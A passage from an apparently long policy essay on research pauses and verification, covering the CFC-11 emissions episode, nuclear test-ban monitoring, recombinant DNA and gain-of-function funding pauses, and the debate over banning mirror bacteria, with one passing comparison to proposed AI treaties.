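Detection took about five years and the response about one. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat credits the parties' swift response, which is probably partly right. But emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production there was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have begun before the scientists published anything. The Conversation (2019) notes that the Chinese authorities had already been closing illegal plants for several years.

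Inspections never fully accounted for the CFC-11 emissions measured in the atmosphere. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that over 85% of the Chinese foam companies it surveyed confirmed using the gas, but official inspectors found only small amounts of production. Much of the new CFC-11 is still inside foams and will leak for decades. Scientists estimate that foams hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes more of it than they would have without the illegal production. According to IISD, a 2021 report to the parties nevertheless concluded that the episode would not substantially delay the recovery of the ozone layer.

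Parties have been slower to act where the protocol permits the activity. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and such uses to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to the study. The official assessment of 2022 had already reported higher emissions than expected, but the exemption remained. Officials would have to negotiate a new limit against companies that have been following the rules, whereas with CFC-11 they only had to enforce an existing one.

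### Nuclear tests and the demand for verification

In nuclear diplomacy, governments argued about monitoring before they would agree to a limit. Each side feared that if it stopped testing, the other would continue in secret. After a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958, Eisenhower said that progress depended on the ability to establish effective controls and on countries' willingness to accept them. Proposed AI treaties also depend on both.

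According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts could detect most tests in the air or the sea from sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. For underground tests, they relied on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, and they had records from only one small American explosion. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought could identify 90% of events equivalent to at least 5 kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT).

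More research soon made agreement harder. American tests in October 1958 suggested that the network would be reliable only for explosions above 20 kilotons. A physicist at the RAND Corporation then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton test, though by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

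Another error concerned the size of permitted tests. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. It used the relation *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons, which puts the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet site gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so the same limit would have held Soviet tests there to about 2.5 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March 1960, and neither side knew how strict it would have been.

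The talks then stalled over how many suspicious events foreign inspectors could visit. The American proposal of 1960 assumed that visiting 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating. This meant about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events. The Soviet Union later offered three visits. By 1962 better data had cut the estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year above the threshold. The table shows what these numbers imply if inspectors choose events at random and a visit always exposes a test.

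| | Events a year | Visits | Chance of exposing one secret test | Chance of exposing at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American proposal, 1960 estimate | 67 | 20 | 30% | 83% |
| Soviet offer, 1960 estimate | 67 | 3 | 4% | 21% |
| Soviet offer, 1962 estimate | 12.5 | 3 | 24% | 75% |

On these figures, research had brought the Soviet offer close to what the Americans had first considered sufficient. The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because by 1962 they wanted to ban smaller tests too, and small earthquakes are more common. But Kennedy was still asking for eight to ten visits and Khrushchev offering two or three, and it is hard to believe that seismology alone kept them apart. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva* records that in February 1959 the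 Soviet delegate even objected to international staff at monitoring posts in India, Sweden and Mexico. Richards and Zavales observe that scientists can estimate what a network will detect, but whether that is good enough is a political question.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. It did not mention verification, because each country expected to rely on its own instruments.

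The usual explanation for the gap is the dispute over verification. Fear of fallout also explains it, since tests in the air spread radioactive material around the world and contained underground tests do not. In 1954, fallout from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. After the large test series of 1961 and 1962, radioactivity rose worldwide, and several scientists warned about iodine-131 in milk. Here too, monitoring contributed to the treaty, by alerting people to a harm they could not see.

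The ban on tests in space helps to separate the two explanations. The treaty included it even though such tests were not the main source of fallout and an American panel had concluded in 1962 that they would be hard to detect. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting them in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. Governments were evidently willing to accept weak verification where they had little need to test.

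The availability of a substitute therefore seems important, as it was with CFCs. Both superpowers could continue testing underground, and the American military supported the treaty only on condition that underground testing continued. American strategy was also moving away from very large bombs, which were the hardest to test underground. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both governments more willing to compromise. I doubt the treaty would have come in 1963 without that crisis, but the crisis doesn't explain which tests the treaty covered.

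An earlier pause in testing had shown why verification mattered to the Americans. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 without an agreed inspection system. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began its largest test series so far, which it had plainly been preparing for some time. Other countries detected the explosions at once but had not stopped the preparations, and the American laboratories were not ready to resume testing.

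### The 1996 treaty

The dispute did produce a lot of research. Before 1960 the American government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. An expert panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided the money, which paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Seismologists then found that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size, which gave them a reliable way to tell the two apart. By the late 1960s they could do what American negotiators had wanted in 1963.

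Much of this was learned from the underground tests themselves, which supplied the signals. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of them in the three decades after 1963, or about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

Better monitoring made a complete test ban easier to defend, but great-power relations fit its timing much better. If verification had been the main obstacle, the ban should have followed in the 1970s. It came in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and all five established nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Soviet Union and the United States had stopped in 1991 and 1992, before formal negotiations began. Non-nuclear states had also pressed for the ban when they agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. And the American government had begun to invest heavily in computer simulation and laboratory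 experiments so that it could maintain its weapons without exploding them.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has its own monitoring system, with 170 seismic stations and sensors for sound and radioactive particles, but it still has no binding force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains that the treaty takes effect 180 days after every state on a fixed list has ratified it. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 178 states have ratified it, but only 35 of the 44 on the list. The nine that have not ratified it are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran.

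This rule is very demanding. If each of the 44 countries had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, there would be about a 10% chance that all of them would ratify. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals. No single country could block it, and it took effect in less than 16 months.

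The American Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the country might one day need to test its ageing weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia, which had ratified the treaty in 2000, revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. More sensors could not resolve the American concern about ageing weapons or the Russian complaint.

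The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty's on-site inspections, over which the talks stalled in the early 1960s, cannot begin until it takes effect. In the 25 years after 1998, no state other than North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon. That restraint rests largely on national moratoria, which a government can end at any time. If the treaty were in force, a party would have to give six months' notice before withdrawing and explain why.

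## What did pauses in genetic and pathogen research achieve?

Biologists and their funders have paused research for time to assess a danger before going further, whereas governments halted nuclear tests for a different reason.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists had learned to splice DNA from different species | Two types of experiment, voluntarily and worldwide | 7 months |
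| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Two laboratories had made bird flu spread between ferrets | Experiments that could help the virus spread between mammals, voluntarily and worldwide | 12 months |
| US funding, 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | Federal money for making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months |
| US funding, 2025 | A presidential order | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen | Still in force in September 2026 |

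Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability or improves an existing one. Most of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *Prologue to the Blog Series*, a 2025 essay on governing synthetic biology, quotes Berg's account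 of the fear that harmless microbes might start to cause cancer or become drug-resistant human pathogens.

The letter asked for a halt until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The moratorium ended because scientists met the second condition. The about 140 people who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 knew little more about the hazards than Berg had known in July, but they agreed that researchers could work safely by matching the containment to the estimated risk. Researchers would use both secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Most experiments could resume on those terms, but a few of the most dangerous would have to wait.

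The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made this approach a condition of its grants in June 1976. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned some experiments.

Most of the research on the hazards came after the moratorium. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues then tested one of the original fears. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

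The evidence was only one reason for relaxing the rules. Researchers disliked them, new companies wanted to make insulin in bacteria, and Congress had been considering stricter legislation. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists with a stake in the work dominated the assessment of its risks. The assessments also focused on accidents and largely ignored misuse. Still, scientists have used these methods routinely for decades without causing any known epidemic, so the conclusion about accidents seems to have been right.

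The guidelines are still in use. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. Within a year of its start, the moratorium had become a set of limits that officials could adjust as they learned, which is the parallel order.

### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 influenza has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made an H5 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. In January 2012 they and more than thirty colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might produce more such viruses, but said they would continue to test viruses found in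 nature.

The pause lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that it ended in January 2013 and that the American government published new policies the following month. One of these set conditions for funding similar experiments with H5N1.

New information did change one decision that year, about what the two teams should publish. An American advisory board had asked them to leave key details out of their papers. It reversed itself in March 2012, after they revised the papers and made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. But nobody produced an agreed estimate of how likely such a virus was to escape, and the scientists resumed work because they judged that governments had had enough time to write rules.

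Those rules applied to few projects. The government already required its agencies to review risky work on 15 pathogens and toxins, and in September 2014 it gave universities similar duties. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had checked a few hundred projects on these pathogens and found that a handful needed special attention.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Both accidents weakened the claim that leading laboratories could be trusted not to make basic mistakes, though neither involved an enhanced virus.

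On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it.

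Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years.

How much risk the pause avoided depends heavily on which estimate is right. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) cites the virologist Michael Imperiale's guess that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such research, a handful of them in the United States. If five American laboratories stopped for the full 38 months, the pause prevented about 16 laboratory-years of work. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, this avoided a 0.16% to 1.6% chance of a pandemic, and by Fouchier's, a chance of about one in two billion.

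### The Gryphon assessment

To inform the decision about what to do next, NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, about $1 million to assess risks and benefits. The final assessment, published in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages.

Gryphon modelled how particular changes to a virus would affect the chance and size of an outbreak after an accident. It found that many changes made little difference, but a few could make a virus much riskier than the natural strain, such as those that helped a coronavirus spread more easily or a seasonal influenza virus escape existing immunity.

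Gryphon found that some gain-of-function work was hard to replace. Influenza viruses that grow better in eggs speed up vaccine production, and coronaviruses adapted to mice let researchers test drugs and vaccines. The benefits for surveillance were more limited. Experiments can identify mutations to look for in wild viruses, but the same mutation may behave differently in another strain, and countries sample too few animals to find such mutations quickly.

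The assessment had two large gaps. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because data on accidents and human error in high-security laboratories were too poor for reliable estimates of absolute risk. For example, a regulator who knows that a modification raises the risk from an accident tenfold still does not know whether that risk rose from one in a billion to one in 100 million or from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Gryphon also described most benefits only in words, so regulators could not weigh them numerically against the risks.

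In his essay *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson objects that officials commissioned the assessment only after the controversy had begun and that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits. He is right about the timing, and his complaint about the missing comparison is fair, but his claim that the assessment dealt mainly with risks undervalues Gryphon's long study of the benefits.

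The government's advisory board relied on Gryphon's work when it concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance on that basis in January 2017, and NIH ended the pause that December, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects.

### A review panel with little to review

The 2017 framework covered any pathogen, not just three groups of viruses. Proposals went to a health department panel if they were likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that could probably spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. Surveillance and vaccine development generally fell outside this definition.

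By 2021 the panel had examined three projects. Outsiders could not easily tell whether these were the only ones that posed the danger in question, because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided whether to refer it to the panel. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports critics' claims that the panel approved almost everything it reviewed and never reviewed the coronavirus experiments that NIH was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

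NIH answered that the Wuhan work did not meet the definition, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses in question could infect people. NIH had allowed that grant to continue during the funding pause on the condition that the researchers stop work and report to it if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. This trigger relied on the researchers to report that they had reached it. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the cause of COVID-19 to have become it.

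COVID-19 revealed another weakness in the definition. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) describe an advisory board's proposal to extend review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates, since COVID-19 had been devastating because it was very contagious.

### From the 2024 policy to a ban

The White House announced stricter rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Supporters quoted by the Harvard Chan School called the rules the clearest in the world for this research, but wanted Congress to extend them to privately funded work. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of substantial new burdens on researchers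 and institutions.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, so nobody found out who was right. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the policy as introduced "and then quickly rescinded". The same order sent the DNA-screening rules back for revision and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place.

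The new policy took 441 days. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, and it replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It sorts research with biological agents into two categories:

- Dangerous gain-of-function research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund it. The outcomes include greater harmfulness, resistance to treatment, easier spread, a new range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms also counts.
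- Potential dangerous gain-of-function research "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes. A single independent body reviews it, and agencies may fund it only if the review finds that it does not belong in the prohibited category.

Under the 2017 framework, the funding agency chose which projects to refer, whereas the new body will see researchers' written declarations and may each year audit up to 25% of those that report no concern. The policy also requires the lead scientist of a federally funded project to halt it immediately if it turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research, and to report it within 24 hours. Violators face the same penalties as under the DNA-screening policy.

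Privately funded work remains the largest gap. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report such research each year, but those that take none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. Closing the gap would require a new law.

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply, with deadlines in October and November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already flagged stay paused until the review body and the instructions are in place. Like the 2014 funding pause, this one ends when officials complete a procedure, regardless of what anyone has learned about the risk by then.

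### Did the pauses stop useful work?

Microbiologists have objected to each American funding pause, arguing that it blocks preparation for natural epidemics. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says the new policy defines its categories so broadly that it will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

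The projects that officials stopped are the best evidence for the objection. In 2014 officials stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten, so by NIH's own judgement nearly half should have continued. The MERS projects included work to develop animals for testing treatments. In 2025 NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually regard it as a likely source of a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly.

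Supporters of the pauses reply that critics confuse gain-of-function research in general with the small dangerous part of it. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, asks for one example of the dangerous part helping to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. A possible answer is the mouse-adapted SARS virus, which researchers made more harmful to mice and later used to test remdesivir, which became a treatment for COVID-19. But a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people, so Wain-Hobson could say that this work was never in the dangerous part. Both sides could then agree that it should go ahead, yet the 2014 pause would still have covered it, because the pause applied to harm in any mammal.

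The pauses probably hindered surveillance less than laboratory research. The scientists who paused H5N1 work continued to study natural viruses, and the 2014 pause generally did not cover testing of naturally occurring strains. The useful work that these pauses blocked was mostly laboratory research on vaccines, drugs and animal models. Narrower definitions with quick exemptions would have allowed much of it to continue.

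Whether the 2026 policy is narrow enough depends on how officials apply it. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes it in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a single, clear standard that is not intended to impede basic or applied research. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls for years, disagrees that it is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

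The text supports Lipsitch's concern. It bans a category of research on the grounds that the benefits never justify the risks, but a footnote calls for weighing the benefit of medical countermeasures when deciding whether research belongs in that category. Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vaccine study. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria. These would make decisions more consistent, though someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

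### Did the studies change the decisions?

The opposite criticism, that the pauses ended without resolving the risk, is largely true. Scientists resumed recombinant DNA work before they had tested its hazards, H5N1 work before there was agreement on how likely an escape was, and other gain-of-function work while its absolute risk was still unknown.

One reply is that a pause can succeed without answering the scientific questions. At Asilomar, scientists found a way to continue their research that would limit the damage if they were wrong, and they used it while they learned more. They could do this because using weakened bacteria could make an escape much less serious. Researchers studying whether a virus can spread through the air between mammals can't weaken it in the same way, because they need to test its ability to spread. They can improve the laboratory, but they still depend on people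 not making mistakes.

The studies affected policy differently in each case. The evidence on recombinant DNA changed the rules after 1978, although commercial and scientific pressure also favored the change. During the H5N1 pause, new information affected publication but apparently not the decision to resume research. Gryphon's assessment helped to change which experiments needed review, and the 2017 framework reflects its finding that a few types of change matter most. The assessment did not determine whether funding should resume, because the White House had said in 2014 that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. No comparable public assessment preceded the 2026 ban, which goes much further than the rules it replaced. The difference seems to come more from a change of government and suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 than from new measurements of risk.

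More time alone would not have shown how likely a laboratory is to cause a pandemic. A dozen laboratories doing this work would have to go about 250 years without causing one to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% per laboratory-year. Time spent in a pause doesn't count towards that total, because the laboratories are not doing the work. Researchers could learn much faster from smaller events such as spills, torn gloves and infections that don't spread, as airlines learn from near misses.

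American reporting of these events is incomplete. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, laboratories must report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, but this requirement comes from the guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, which may not cover an accident with an unmodified virus. The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would extend the guidelines to all biohazards and includes new templates for reporting incidents. If the final version requires full reports and a record of the hours people work with each pathogen, NIH could begin to calculate the accident rates that Gryphon needed a decade earlier.

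## What if the first successful experiment could itself cause the catastrophe?

Laboratories can learn from spills and torn gloves because most accidents with pathogens stay small, but an accident with a mirror bacterium might not. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and many of the scientists who know most about how to do it now think nobody should. Learning first is a problem here because the most informative experiment would be to create the organism, which could then escape or be copied.

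### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. With minor exceptions, all known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. Handedness matters because molecules have to fit together to interact. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot digest.

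A mirror bacterium would have the reverse of every such molecule. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, so somebody would have to build one. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), two scientists urged their colleagues as early as 1992 to think through the implications before anyone built one.

The first thorough analysis of the danger from mirror bacteria came in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

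Their first concern is that the immune system might not clear mirror bacteria. Immune cells cut a microbe's proteins into short pieces and display them, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that it could not clear might multiply until they killed the host. Many animals share these defences, and plants seem to have similar weaknesses, so a mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species.

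The second concern is that little would keep its numbers down outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

A mirror bacterium's most obvious weakness is food, because many nutrients also have a handedness. But some don't, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments and the bodies of possible hosts contain enough of them. Engineers could also enable a mirror bacterium to use ordinary glucose.

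Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not estimate the probability of this.

They estimated in 2024 that the ability to make mirror life was at least ten years away. In *Think Global Health*, two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years and named two missing steps. Chemists cannot yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and nobody has created even a normal living bacterium from entirely non-living parts. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time.

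Researchers have made progress on the second step. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell has normal handedness and is not really alive, but a method for building a living cell from normal parts would probably also work with mirror parts.

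### Responses to the warning

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. It opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two experts writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist whose long-term goal was still to create it.

Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the warning in 2025. Cuéllar and colleagues report that the committee supported the main findings, and according to the National Academies' account, it also saw value in further work on mirror molecules. This is probably the most useful outside check so far, because people involved in the warning organised or took part in many of the other responses. Relman, for example, signed the warning, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of it, asked the National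 Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop.

Participants in that workshop did not reach a consensus. One of them, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Others thought that natural barriers might stop anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and several wanted research to narrow the disagreement.

Two international bodies have recommended action before the evidence is conclusive, though neither has enforcement powers. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report of July 2025. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules.

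Funders have more direct influence. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support research aimed at creating mirror life, or have said that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The American policy of July 2026 went further by prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. When scientists and policymakers met in Singapore that September, there was still no binding global ban, and many national restrictions did not cover privately funded work.

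### What researchers can learn without making one

Much of the disagreement concerns questions that researchers can study safely, at least in part.

| Question | What they can study without mirror bacteria | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would immune systems respond? | How animals and lab-grown tissues react to mirror proteins and sugars | The response to a living cell that multiplies |
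| Could it feed itself? | How ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness, and how common those nutrients are | Whether it could compete with natural microbes for food |
| Would predators control it? | Whether predators can digest mirror molecules | Whether predators would adapt, and how fast |
| Would it spread? | Mathematical models and the history of invasive species | Its behaviour in a real ecosystem |

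Some of this work could be reassuring. One group of scientists replied to the warning by proposing that immune systems might recognise mirror versions of glycans, the sugars that coat cells. The National Academies' report mentions evidence that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against a mirror bacterium, but nobody has tested this. Most of the evidence for immune evasion comes from studies of individual molecules, and a whole cell might provoke a response that single molecules do not.

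An invented example shows how much a safe study could change the estimate. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a mirror bacterium to feed itself outside the laboratory, evade immune systems and evade predators, and that it has an independent 50% chance of being able to do each. The chance that it can do all three is 12.5%. If experiments with mirror sugars lowered the estimated chance of immune evasion to 10%, the combined chance would fall to 2.5%.

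That would be a large improvement from some laboratory work, but 2.5% is still far too high when the loss could include much of life on Earth. The three conditions may also not be independent. And a finding that mirror bacteria would starve would offer little lasting reassurance, because an engineer could modify them so that they could feed.

Answering the remaining questions would require a living mirror bacterium. The Singapore organisers write that without creating one, nobody can confirm whether it would outcompete other bacteria in the wild or infect many species. Even creating one might not be enough. Experiments in a sealed laboratory could show whether amoebae eat it or whether it grows in blood, but finding out how it behaves in an ecosystem would mean releasing it.

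Researchers could try to make the experiment safer by designing the bacterium to depend on nutrients that do not exist in nature. Suppose one bacterium in a million evolves a way around each dependency, independently of the others. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about a million would get past one dependency and about one would get past two. Three dependencies would probably stop them all, but this estimate does not account for human error.

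The same safeguards do much less against deliberate misuse. According to the Think Global Health article, once the organism had been built, someone with only moderate training in molecular biology could remove them. Other groups could also copy the method and leave the safeguards out. An experiment could therefore succeed without anything escaping and still make a catastrophe much more likely.

The 2024 warning would allow mirror life if "compelling evidence" showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous, but that condition is hard to meet if such evidence can come only from making it. At the workshop, the bioethicist Alta Charo criticised a similar condition in an earlier call to hold off on heritable gene editing until there was a "societal consensus". Nobody had defined that consensus, so she considered the moratorium a veiled prohibition. Supporters of the ban on mirror life could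 answer this kind of objection by stating in advance which results with mirror molecules would change their minds.

### RAND's case against waiting for signs

The strongest rejection of learning first comes from *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, which RAND published in July 2026. They argue that adaptive governance, meaning rules that change as evidence arrives, would provide little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs. They also argue that reacting after the first successful experiment would be no better, because containment might already be impossible.

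An adaptive speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed relaxes when a technology grows without causing harm. But we would learn nothing about the danger of mirror life from ten more years without a mirror-life disaster, because there would have been no mirror life to cause one.

The first mirror cell might be feeble, which could give scientists time to study it and stop. Adamala and colleagues say that it would be only as robust as the natural strain that served as its template, and the first synthetic cells barely manage to divide. But Adamala and colleagues also think that genetic engineering could turn a slow, specialised mirror bacterium into a fast-growing one. Once scientists had made even a weak mirror cell, the hardest part would be over and others would know that it was possible.

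Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may still try to make mirror life, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism or want a weapon. Their strategy therefore depends on cooperation between scientific powers, especially the United States and China, through shared risk assessments and open research. They consider secrecy unworkable because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and destabilising because it would make each side suspect the other. They also want the United States to commit to not making mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is.

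That last commitment would have been very hard to get in the nuclear test talks, where each side feared falling behind. It is more reasonable for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that spread through the world's ecosystems would harm the country that made it as well as its enemies, and having one would not protect a country from anyone else's. A government that thinks it could control the organism would find the commitment less persuasive, which is why Kalra and colleagues emphasize shared assessments of the risk so strongly.

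Signs that mirror life is dangerous may not come in time, but there will be signs that researchers are getting closer to creating it, such as longer mirror proteins, better synthetic cells or a mirror ribosome (the structure that builds a cell's proteins). Governments can tie rules to these advances.

### Decision points or a firebreak

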